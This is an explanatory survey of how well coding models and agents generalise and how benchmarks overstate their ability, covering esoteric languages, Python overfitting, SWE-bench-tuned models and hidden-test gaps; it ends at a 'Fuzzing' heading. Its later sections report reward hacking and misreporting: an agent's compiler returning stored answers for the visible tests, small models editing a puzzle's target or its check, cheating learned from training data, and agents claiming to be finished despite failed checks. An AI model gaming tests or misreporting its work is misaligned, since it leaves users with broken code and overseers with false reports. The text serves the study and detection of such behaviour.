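The first eight plus signs put 8 in the first cell. The part in square brackets adds 8 to the second cell and subtracts 1 from the first, and it repeats until the first cell reaches zero. The second cell then contains 64. The program moves to it, adds 1 and prints character number 65, which is A. The language has no named variables, so one misplaced arrow makes every later command act on the wrong cell.

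Sharma and Chopra gave five models the language's documentation and tried five ways of prompting them. Some of these included worked examples, and others allowed up to five rounds of correction after a failed run. The best result in each language was:

| Language | Best score, any model and method |
|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% |
| Brainfuck | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | 1.2% |
| Whitespace | 0% |

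All the solved problems came from the easiest of four difficulty levels. Giving the models three worked examples raised their scores by only 0.8 points on average. Allowing eight attempts per problem also helped little, so the failures were not just bad luck on the first try.

The kind of error GPT-5.4 made depended on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote syntactically valid programs, but many of them did the wrong thing. In the three rarer languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts had errors that kept them from running.

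Scarce training data can't explain the whole gap between the models' results in Python and in these languages, because the languages' inventors made them awkward on purpose. Even an experienced programmer with the documentation would write Brainfuck slowly and make mistakes. The models failed to write such programs when given almost no help, but the experiment does not show how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity.

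### Agents that wrote their own code generators

The results changed when the models could work as coding agents. In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) followed up Sharma and Chopra's benchmark with *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, which gave agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages. They left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

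Each agent worked through the problems in order, kept its files from one problem to the next, and could run code without limit. It could submit up to three programs per problem. After each submission, it saw how many of the six hidden tests had passed but not which ones. The scores below therefore come from a setup that allows more attempts than ordinary pass@1.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
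|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved no Whitespace problems in the first study but solved all of them in the second. It missed only one of the 320 problems across the four languages, so this version of the test can hardly measure how much better a stronger agent is. The same six agents differ enormously on this test but all score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

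In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often did not write the target language themselves. They wrote Python programs whose output was code in that language, a technique called metaprogramming. A simple generator for Brainfuck might look like this:

```python
def set_cell(value):
    return "[-]" + "+" * value

def print_text(text):
    return "".join(set_cell(ord(c)) + "." for c in text)
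```

The first function produces the commands that empty a cell and fill it with a given number. The second uses the first to produce code that prints a piece of text. `print_text("Hi")` produces 185 characters of Brainfuck, and the programmer never has to count plus signs. The agents' own generators were much more capable, with named memory cells, decimal arithmetic and branches.

On one early problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten 1,884-character Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests. The instructions had not suggested using a generator.

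To find out how much the generators mattered, the researchers banned them. Opus then solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the benefit came from working in a familiar language. Even without generators, both agents solved about a third of the problems, far more than any model in the first study, so running and correcting their own code evidently helped a great deal too.

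Weaker agents improved little when told about the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice. It solved 64 when it also received a small library of helper functions, which was drawn from the stronger agents' work and contained no solutions to the test problems. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 solved problems to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could apply the strategy but had trouble building the tools for it, while Haiku could not use the tools well when given them.

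Whether this counts as generalising depends on which ability is meant. The ban shows that neither agent can write Brainfuck nearly as well as it writes Python. But both can deliver working programs in a language they have rarely seen, which is what a user would normally want. A generator works only if its author understands the target language's rules exactly, and a good one can be reused on problems its author has not yet read. Human programmers do much the same when they write in a convenient language and let a compiler produce the machine code.

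The experiment is not a clean test of support generalisation, which requires kinds of program that are absent from the training data. The algorithms were familiar, and only the language was unusual. Brainfuck is also well known among programmers, and public code includes generators for it. Sharma and colleagues could not inspect the training data and do not claim that the languages were new to the models. A language invented for the experiment and kept private would make a cleaner test.

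### Strong in Python and weak in Rust

Models can also perform unevenly across widely used languages. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 openly available models in 12 languages on contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which had accepted solutions only in Python. The problem descriptions do not depend on a language, and the researchers converted all the tests to plain text input and output so that the same tests could grade a program in any of the 12.

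The table gives pass@1 for four of the models, averaged over ten runs, on problems published from February to May 2025. The last column covers all 12 languages.

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | Scala | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 56.7% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
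| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 22.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenReasoning-Nemotron score only two points apart in Python, but in Rust DeepSeek-R1 solves 63.1% of the problems and OpenReasoning-Nemotron 2.8%. Ivanova and colleagues call this overfitting to Python, meaning that training has made a model good at Python without a matching gain in other languages. The problems are identical, so OpenReasoning-Nemotron must often be able to produce a suitable algorithm in Python but fail to implement it in Rust.

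The time limit does not explain Python's advantage, because every program had the same six seconds per test and Python usually runs more slowly than Rust or C++.

Not all models overfit this severely. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 70% in most of the 12 languages, and three of the four models in the table did slightly better in C++ than in Python. A Python score is a reasonable guide to general programming ability for some models but a very poor one for others, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

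### New kinds of task in a familiar project

Training on one kind of work can have a similarly narrow effect. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, the position paper that reports the Django experiment JetBrains described. They presented it at a workshop at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

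The researchers took seven public models that other teams had fine-tuned to do well on SWE-bench. Most had been trained on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent working through an issue. Because so much of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, training that taught a general skill should also have improved the models' results on other Django tasks.

Shibaev and colleagues had models write, complete and repair functions from Django 4.0.4, and supplied an error report for the repairs. They kept related code in the same split, so that none of the 359 test examples was closely related to any of the 3,180 training examples. They also used 341 LiveCodeBench problems. Every model had one attempt, without an agent harness, and the researchers graded the Django tasks with Django's own tests.

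The table shows how many points each retrained model, named in the first column, gained or lost compared with the model it was built from.

| Model | SWE-bench | Write | Finish | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
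| R2EGym-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven models improved greatly on SWE-bench. On the other four tests, their scores fell in 18 cases and rose in 10. Many of these changes are small enough to be chance, since each model had one attempt at a few hundred tasks. Still, six of the seven got worse at repairing broken Django functions, although repair is the task most like fixing an issue.

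The largest losses occurred because SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B sometimes ignored the instructions about how to answer. They had been trained to act step by step in a harness, but here they had to give a complete answer at once. The results therefore combine the training's effect on the models' programming with any damage it did to their ability to work in another format. The other five models mostly followed the format, but even so, only DeepSWE-Preview had more gains than losses.

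DeepSWE-Preview's developers trained it with reinforcement learning. In the route-finding experiment, this method also did less damage than training on repeated worked examples, but DeepSWE-Preview is only one model, which is too few to show a pattern.

Shibaev and colleagues trained models on one Django task at a time, which raised scores on that task by 5.3 to 23.1 points. Scores on the other tests fell in 13 cases and rose in 5. For example, training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to finish half-written functions raised its score on that task from 60.2% to 74.7% but lowered its repair score from 47.4% to 24.5%.

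A large gain on SWE-bench can therefore come from training that does little for other coding tasks. Shibaev and colleagues accept that gains across a broad range of benchmarks, which developers typically report for new general-purpose models, are better evidence of general improvement in coding.

### Private company code

Django is among the projects most familiar to models, but a private codebase is much less likely to be in the training data. Specific Labs built its Real-SWE benchmark from code it licensed from companies. Specific Labs has an interest in the result, because its benchmark is more valuable if private code exposes weaknesses that don't show up on public benchmarks.

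One task is to fix a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate for each buyer's address from an outside provider, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt regardless. The repaired service must use the right test or live account for each business, report any address the provider rejects while still letting the invoice go through, and file each settled sale with the provider. The agent has to work out how the company already handles all this from the code and the connected services.

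Each model ran in its developer's own harness where there was one, eight times on each of ten tasks.

| Model | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.2% |

The differences between neighbouring models are small. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 27, and consistently solving one more task would add 10 percentage points to a model's score. The low scores overall are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 61.2% of the tasks in *E2E-SWE* with little sign of copying, but scored 16.2% here.

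Unfamiliar code is only one possible reason. The *E2E-SWE* tasks come with a written specification, while Specific Labs deliberately leaves details for the agent to find. A single Real-SWE task can also involve several programs, databases and outside services. To isolate the effect of private code, researchers would have to compare these results with results on equally vague and complicated tasks in public projects. Without that comparison, Real-SWE shows that agents often fail at this kind of company work, but not that unfamiliar code is the cause.

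### Algorithms that nobody had published

The clearest evidence that a model can go beyond its training data is that it solves a problem no one had solved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published two algorithms that its models had found, one for the Fourier transform and one for multiplying whole numbers. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. For n measurements, the direct method takes about n² steps, while the fast Fourier transform, in wide use since the 1960s, takes about n log n.

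The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that both new algorithms need very slightly fewer than n log n steps. The mathematician David Harvey wrote that month in a note on the multiplication algorithm that experts had widely believed n log n was the best possible.

On 24 November, OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard linear-circuit model, which counts additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. For n measurements, it takes about n × √(log n) operations, and no method of this kind can use fewer. Andreas Maier described the result in December in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. The result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For a million measurements, n log n is about 20 million and n × √(log n) is about 4.5 million. Both counts leave out constant factors, so the method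 with the lower count may not be faster in practice.

No model could have memorised these algorithms, because they were new. The models could draw on decades of published mathematics, as human researchers do, but the results show that language models can do more than repeat or lightly adapt solutions they have seen. Whatever keeps the networks in the small-model experiments close to their training examples did not prevent these discoveries.

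However, readers cannot tell from a discovery how often the system succeeds. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A model that succeeds every time would produce the same published algorithm. To tell the two models apart, readers need the number of attempts, including those on unsolved problems.

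In mathematics, a low success rate only makes a proof more expensive to find, because one correct proof settles the question and failed attempts harm nobody. Someone who asks an agent to fix a billing system usually gets one result and has to rely on it. This is why a model can find a new algorithm for the Fourier transform while models from the same period fail most of their attempts at Real-SWE.

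A large search also needs a reliable way to recognise success. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so a proof it accepts can be trusted however many attempts came before it. Most software has only tests, and a search that keeps whatever passes them may return an incorrect program, like the ones that filled the bag by value per unit of weight.

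## Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones

A coding agent usually writes some code, runs the tests it can see and revises the code until they pass. This is a small search that ends at the first program to pass the visible tests, whether or not it does what the user asked for. The search could end at `spread_lookup` or `spread_rule` as easily as at `spread_complete`.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes every test suite as a proxy for what the user wants. A proxy can accept an incorrect program (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Tests that are good enough for ordinary code can become unreliable when an agent searches for a program that passes them. If one incorrect program in a hundred passes by accident, a search through 200 incorrect programs has an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes.

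### Testing features separately and together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents that build whole programs satisfy the visible tests and little else. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, unfinished starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. An average of 93 more tests are hidden from it.

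Each visible test exercises one feature, while the hidden tests combine several. In the task to build an SQL database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group rows, and another might filter the groups. A hidden test might ask for the average salary in every department with more than five employees, which takes all three. The specification states that people will use the program in such combined ways, and the reference version passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that a program that follows the specification should pass both sets too. Their measure is

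gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A program that passes 48 of 50 visible tests (96%) and 60 of 100 hidden ones (60%) has a gap of 36 percentage points.

The researchers made roughly 2,000 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models from late 2025 and early 2026. In each run, a search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code. One search method refined a single version step by step, another did the same but kept the best version so far, and a third branched from whichever version had the highest score on the visible tests.

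Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, so the visible tests alone would have made the models look almost equally good, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under all three search methods. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, generally had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap.

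The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on the longest tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. However, program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and the longest group contains just eight tasks, so the trend gives little help in predicting the gap on a particular project.

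### What longer searches and more tests do

The typical gap between visible and hidden test scores stayed above zero however long the search ran, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew. This suggests that large gaps don't arise only because agents stop too early. Another search step can fix a real fault, but it can also find a program that scores well for the wrong reason, and the search cannot distinguish between the two.

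One run on the C compiler task shows this. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can execute. Early in the run, the agent wrote a genuine compiler, which passed about half of the visible tests. The agent later wrote a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. The search kept this version because it scored higher on the visible tests. The table compares both programs with two others from the study.

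| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The gap is informative only alongside the hidden score, because a poor program can also have a small gap. The genuine compiler from the search has a smaller gap than Claude's C Compiler but passes only about half as many hidden tests, and a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

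Claude Opus 4.6 had written Claude's C Compiler earlier, under human supervision rather than through the search, using a collection of more than 900 C programs as tests. The compiler handled valid programs well. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid ones, such as a program that defines the same variable twice, which the collection had never tested for. Its score on the hidden tests may also be too high, because 150 of the 299 tests came from the same collection. If it passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the rest.

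Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed effects. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra tests help an agent that could write the right program but had no reason to, and can do harm when the combinations are hard to get right.

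In an earlier study that accompanies *SpecBench*, the same team had agents speed up kernels (small programs for graphics processors) and improve algorithms for planning problems. The team counted a case as reward hacking if the visible measure improved but the intended result did not. On the kernels, the share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The team also tried asking the agent to check its own work for gaming whenever its score improved. This lowered the average rate on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on the planning problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

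### Gaming and honest failure

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not by itself show reward hacking, because ordinary mistakes have the same effect. Suppose an agent honestly attempts every feature, and each one passes its own test but has a 10% chance of failing in combination with others. If these failures are independent, a hidden test that uses four features passes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a gap of 34 points without any reward hacking.

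Two programs that Khalifa and colleagues collected show the difference between an ordinary bug and gaming. In one task, a program must lower and rearrange a list of numbers so that the list starts at 1 and never rises by more than 1 at a time, then report the largest number it can reach. One model's program used a general method but did not set the first number to 1. It passed because every visible list already contained a 1, but it would return 6 instead of 2 for the list `[5, 6]`. The researchers class this as an ordinary bug. In another task, a model's program checked for the two lists in the visible tests, returned their answers, and gave 0 for anything else. This is gaming, and the program works in essentially the same way as `spread_lookup`.

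The cases in *SpecBench* divide in the same way. The compiler with stored answers cannot be an honest attempt. But the SQL database had working code for each feature, and it failed because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the faulty programs had features that did not work together or missed unusual cases. The large gaps are therefore good evidence that visible tests overstate quality, but much weaker evidence that agents tried to game them.

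Newer agents also tend to stop too soon. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has agents extend their own code over a series of steps. For six of the models, the median failed step used only 24% to 37% of the available time. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no failed check or missing requirement. Claude Fable 5.1's web page layout program passed every visible test but sized floating elements incorrectly. Only 2 visible tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden ones.

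An agent's own tests offer little protection against this, because an agent that misreads the specification will write tests that share its mistake. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) finds a related weakness. In 75.3% of failures, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or checked a convenient stand-in. For example, an agent might test a new internal function that merges records while the live service still uses the old one. Such carelessness can leave the user with a broken program even when the agent isn't trying to game the tests.

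### Training a model to pass tests

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests, so the same weakness can shape what a model learns. Khalifa and colleagues built a small environment where they could observe this exactly. The model gets several numbers and must combine all of them with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both its answer file and the test file. The true answer is easy to verify separately, so a solution that passes the test but is mathematically wrong must be gaming the test.

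In one puzzle, the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 must be combined to make 57. One solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 = 57. A small Qwen model tried several combinations without reaching 57, then changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Another changed the check so that it would accept any answer.

When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, only two of eight models learned to cheat. They then trained the others on worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They kept every example that passed the test, about 15,600, and 1.2% of these contained cheating. That was enough for some of the models to learn to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat before, now cheated in 96% of its answers.

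The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, where the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that gamed them rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. A language model judged which programs gamed the tests, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial, so the exact figures are uncertain. Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating on the number puzzles near zero and gave the highest rate of correct answers, about 78%. The experiment used small models and an artificial puzzle, but models could realistically learn to cheat this way in practice, because developers often select training examples by whether they pass tests.

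*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar problem in full-sized coding tasks. The Qwen team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that reviewed everything the agent did and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original developers' fix. The total pass rate in the table is the sum of the study's rates for clean passes, which did not trigger the monitor, and suspicious passes.

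| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor | Clean passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

On every benchmark, monitoring lowered the total pass rate and raised the clean pass rate. Someone who looked only at the resolve rate would have chosen the model that took more shortcuts. Hidden tests could not have revealed the problem, because a fix copied from the original developers may be entirely correct. The clean pass rate is also limited, since it includes passes that used shortcuts the monitor failed to recognise. The team regularly reviewed new runs and added the shortcuts it found to the monitor's list.

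### Tests that contradict the task

A benchmark can separate gaming from honest failure in any model by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by taking tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changing the tests so that they directly conflict with the written specification.

The specification might still define `spread` as the difference between the largest and smallest numbers, while a changed test requires `[3, 8]` to give 6. A program that follows the specification returns 5 and fails. An agent can't score highly here through incompetence, so a pass is evidence that it put the tests ahead of the specification. Khalifa and colleagues cite a pass rate of up to 76% for leading models on the more realistic versions of these tasks. Those models are now more than a year old.

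This result measures what models do when they cannot pass the tests honestly. It does not mean that they game 76% of ordinary tasks, which they can often pass by doing the work. How much a model is to blame for passing also depends on its instructions. In real projects the description is sometimes out of date and the tests are right, and an agent told to make the tests pass may reasonably do so. The best response is usually to point out the contradiction, but a pass rate alone does not show whether the model did.

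Ordinary benchmarks can accidentally include tests that contradict the specification. *SpecGuard* (2026) tries to detect these conflicts before an agent starts work, by having a model write formal versions of the specification and the tests and then connect the two. It detected the conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 runs, or 62%. In most of the remaining runs, the model did not finish connecting the two, while 153 runs ended in an incorrect verdict. The method can flag many broken tasks, but a task it does not flag may still be broken.

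### Passing hidden tests without doing the task

Hidden tests lose some of their value if an agent learns the results while it works. In *Building to the Test* (2026), two agents had to rebuild an on-screen data table as a library that other programs could use. Such a library cannot run on its own, so the 222 hidden tests ran on a demonstration page. In some conditions, the agents could learn the names of the failing behaviours, but they never saw the test code.

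With this feedback, the agents reached nearly perfect scores, but the library that the user had requested could be missing, or present but unused. The tests could detect only whether the demonstration page worked. The study shows that keeping the test code secret is not enough to prevent this if the agent can use the test results to guide its work. It covers a single task and 18 runs, so it can't show how common the problem is.

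*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loophole in migrations, where an agent must move a whole project from an old technology to a new one without changing its behaviour. An agent can pass behavioural tests by copying the old implementation, so the benchmark of 20 migrations checks that the migration took place before testing whether the program still works.

Agents can also ignore explicit requirements. The tasks in *SWE-Gate* (2026) include constraints taken from real code reviews, which are tested separately from the program's function. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests and would have counted as successes on an ordinary benchmark, 221 (34%) broke constraints that the agent had been given.

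### Requirements that the task never states

Hidden tests can also be unfair to a correct program. *Relic* (2026) sets out the rule that a benchmark may hide its test inputs but not its requirements. If the task is to read JSON and CSV files, an unseen JSON file is a fair hidden test, but a YAML file is not, because YAML is not in the task description.

In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Fei Ding (2026) calls such a mismatch a specification-oracle gap. It often arises when a benchmark takes tests from an existing project, such as the Pylint test that requires the name `get_annotation`. Ding built a tool that lists every name, path and fixed value that a test depends on, and classifies each by whether the description states it or lets an agent infer it.

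On SWE-Milestone, 25 of the 98 graded stages of work had at least one test that depended on a name or path the agent could not have inferred. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. The groups may differ in other ways, but a further check supports a direct effect. When Ding withheld a single hidden name from the otherwise correct reference solution, the group of tests that depended on it no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

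Agents still passed the affected groups in about a fifth of runs. Some may have guessed the names, and others may have remembered them, as GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered `edit_only` in OpenAI's February analysis. Testing for unstated requirements can therefore give contaminated models higher scores. Removing the affected tests left the overall ranking on SWE-Milestone much the same but shifted scores within individual projects. So a leaderboard can rank agents reasonably well even if it understates what all of them can do.

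How often tasks have hidden requirements depends a good deal on how people build the benchmark. Ding examined four other benchmarks. Where the task descriptions came from release notes or summaries by language models, a third or more of the tasks had hidden requirements. Where the designers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests, almost none did.

Some mismatches are the agent's fault rather than the benchmark's. *FeatureArc* (2026) examined 1,304 failed stages of work and found that in 236 the hidden tests could not compile. It attributed 228 of these to the agent, most often because the agent's code had missing functions or the wrong types of input and output.

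Some unstated requirements are reasonable too, such as that a web service should not leak passwords. *TestJack* (2026) uses the behaviour of many models to judge whether an agent could have inferred a requirement. It counts a requirement as ambiguous if more than half of the models leave it out of solutions that otherwise pass. This rule is practical, but if most models overlook the same requirement, it counts as ambiguous even when any careful programmer would notice it.

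### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published the audit behind its estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its codebase, with a researcher making the final decision, and five experienced software engineers judged each task separately. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

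Some tasks had tests that were too narrow or too wide, as in SWE-bench Verified. Others had weak test coverage, or descriptions that suggested the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests.

Tests that cover too little make a task easier to pass, while the other three faults usually make it harder. A model can therefore score above 70% even though about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best published score is 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, through incomplete fixes that met the tests, good guesses or remembered details.

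The estimate also leaves out any broken tasks among the 445 that the automatic filter did not flag, because neither review examined them. The two reviews often found different faults in the same task, but both found problems in more than a quarter of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had made five months earlier, and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

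In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of such audits, list the hidden requirements that its tests assume, and give a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then see how much of a model's score depends on faulty tasks.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

A benchmark can avoid most unstated requirements by giving the agent a working program to imitate. MirrorCode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit, does this. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, uses the same idea for 200 open-source programs, from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite.

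Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised set of 50 such tasks, describes how the original benchmark works. The agent gets a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access and must write a new version within six hours and 1,000 steps. The hidden tests come from another agent, which explored the original program with access to its source code. Each test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program, which removes tests that any program would pass.

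The documentation doesn't cover everything, but the agent can settle most questions by experiment. If it is unsure what a command does with an empty file, it can run the original on one. Four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions on such experiments. These experiments give them a check that does not depend on their own reading of the task, which agents often lack in other benchmarks. In *Multi-step SWE*, the use of an independent check was the main difference between runs that passed a step and runs that failed it.

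Stored answers are of little use here because a large program accepts far more inputs than an agent could try, and the agent does not know which ones the hidden tests use. An agent can still fail honestly, since it may never think to try the input that exposes a difference between its program and the original. As with MirrorCode, a model may also remember parts of the public code, although Vetto argues that a model that has seen a program's code cannot necessarily reconstruct it from the program's behaviour.

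A ProgramBench task counts as resolved only if every hidden test passes. Suppose a rebuilt program has a 99.5% chance of passing each of 500 tests, and the chances are independent. It will pass all of them only about 8% of the time (0.995⁵⁰⁰). The program would usually fail on ProgramBench, but its hidden pass rate on SpecBench would be about 99.5%. The pass rate shows how much of the program works, but a user whose files depend on the remaining 0.5% needs to know whether every test passes.

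## Finding failures on rare inputs

Hidden tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include, so a program can pass all of them and still fail on an unusual one. Testers have several ways to look for such inputs. Another version of `spread` shows what each method can find:

```python
def spread_loop(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    low, high = xs[0], 0
    for x in xs:
        low = min(low, x)
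        high = max(high, x)
    return high - low
```

This function handles the empty list and passes the three visible tests. But `high` starts at 0 and can only rise, so the function is wrong for lists whose numbers are all negative, and only for those. For `[-5, -2]`, it returns 0 − (−5) = 5 instead of −2 − (−5) = 3.

### Boundary cases

Boundary testing means choosing inputs at the edges of what a task allows. For `spread`, these include an empty list, a single number, a list of equal numbers and a list with only negative numbers. The all-negative list reveals the bug in `spread_loop`, but only if the tester thinks to try it.

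Tests written by language models often miss boundary values. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) measured how well such tests covered the boundary values that each function should handle. The tests scored about 93% for true-or-false inputs, but only 38.8% for empty inputs, 34.8% for missing values and 23.8% for negative numbers. Models did well when the source code made the relevant value obvious. In `spread_loop`, the line `if not xs` suggests testing an empty list, but nothing suggests testing negative numbers.

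Model-written code has related weaknesses. In *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), attempts to read or write outside the bounds of a list or array made up to 59.9% of the runtime errors in generated C++ programs. Runtime errors stop a program or visibly disrupt it, so this figure excludes silent mistakes like the one in `spread_loop`.

### Property-based testing

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every input, using many generated inputs. It needs the rule itself (the property), a generator of valid inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether a result is acceptable. One property of `spread` is that adding the same number to every element leaves the answer unchanged:

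```python
def check_shift(f, xs, k):
    assert f([x + k for x in xs]) == f(xs)
```

The tester does not need to know the right answer for any list. `spread_loop` returns 5 for `[3, 8]` but 7 for `[-7, -2]`, which is the same list with 10 subtracted from each number, so the check fails.

The choice of property matters as much as the number of inputs. The answer to `spread` is also never negative, but `spread_loop` satisfies this property for every list, so checking it would not expose the bug, however many inputs were tested.

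Models can write useful properties for large programs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, applied two model-based test writers to ten programs, including databases, compilers and deep-learning libraries. They filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that others had filed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so those earlier reports could not have been in the models' training data. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and fixed 23.

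### Fuzzing

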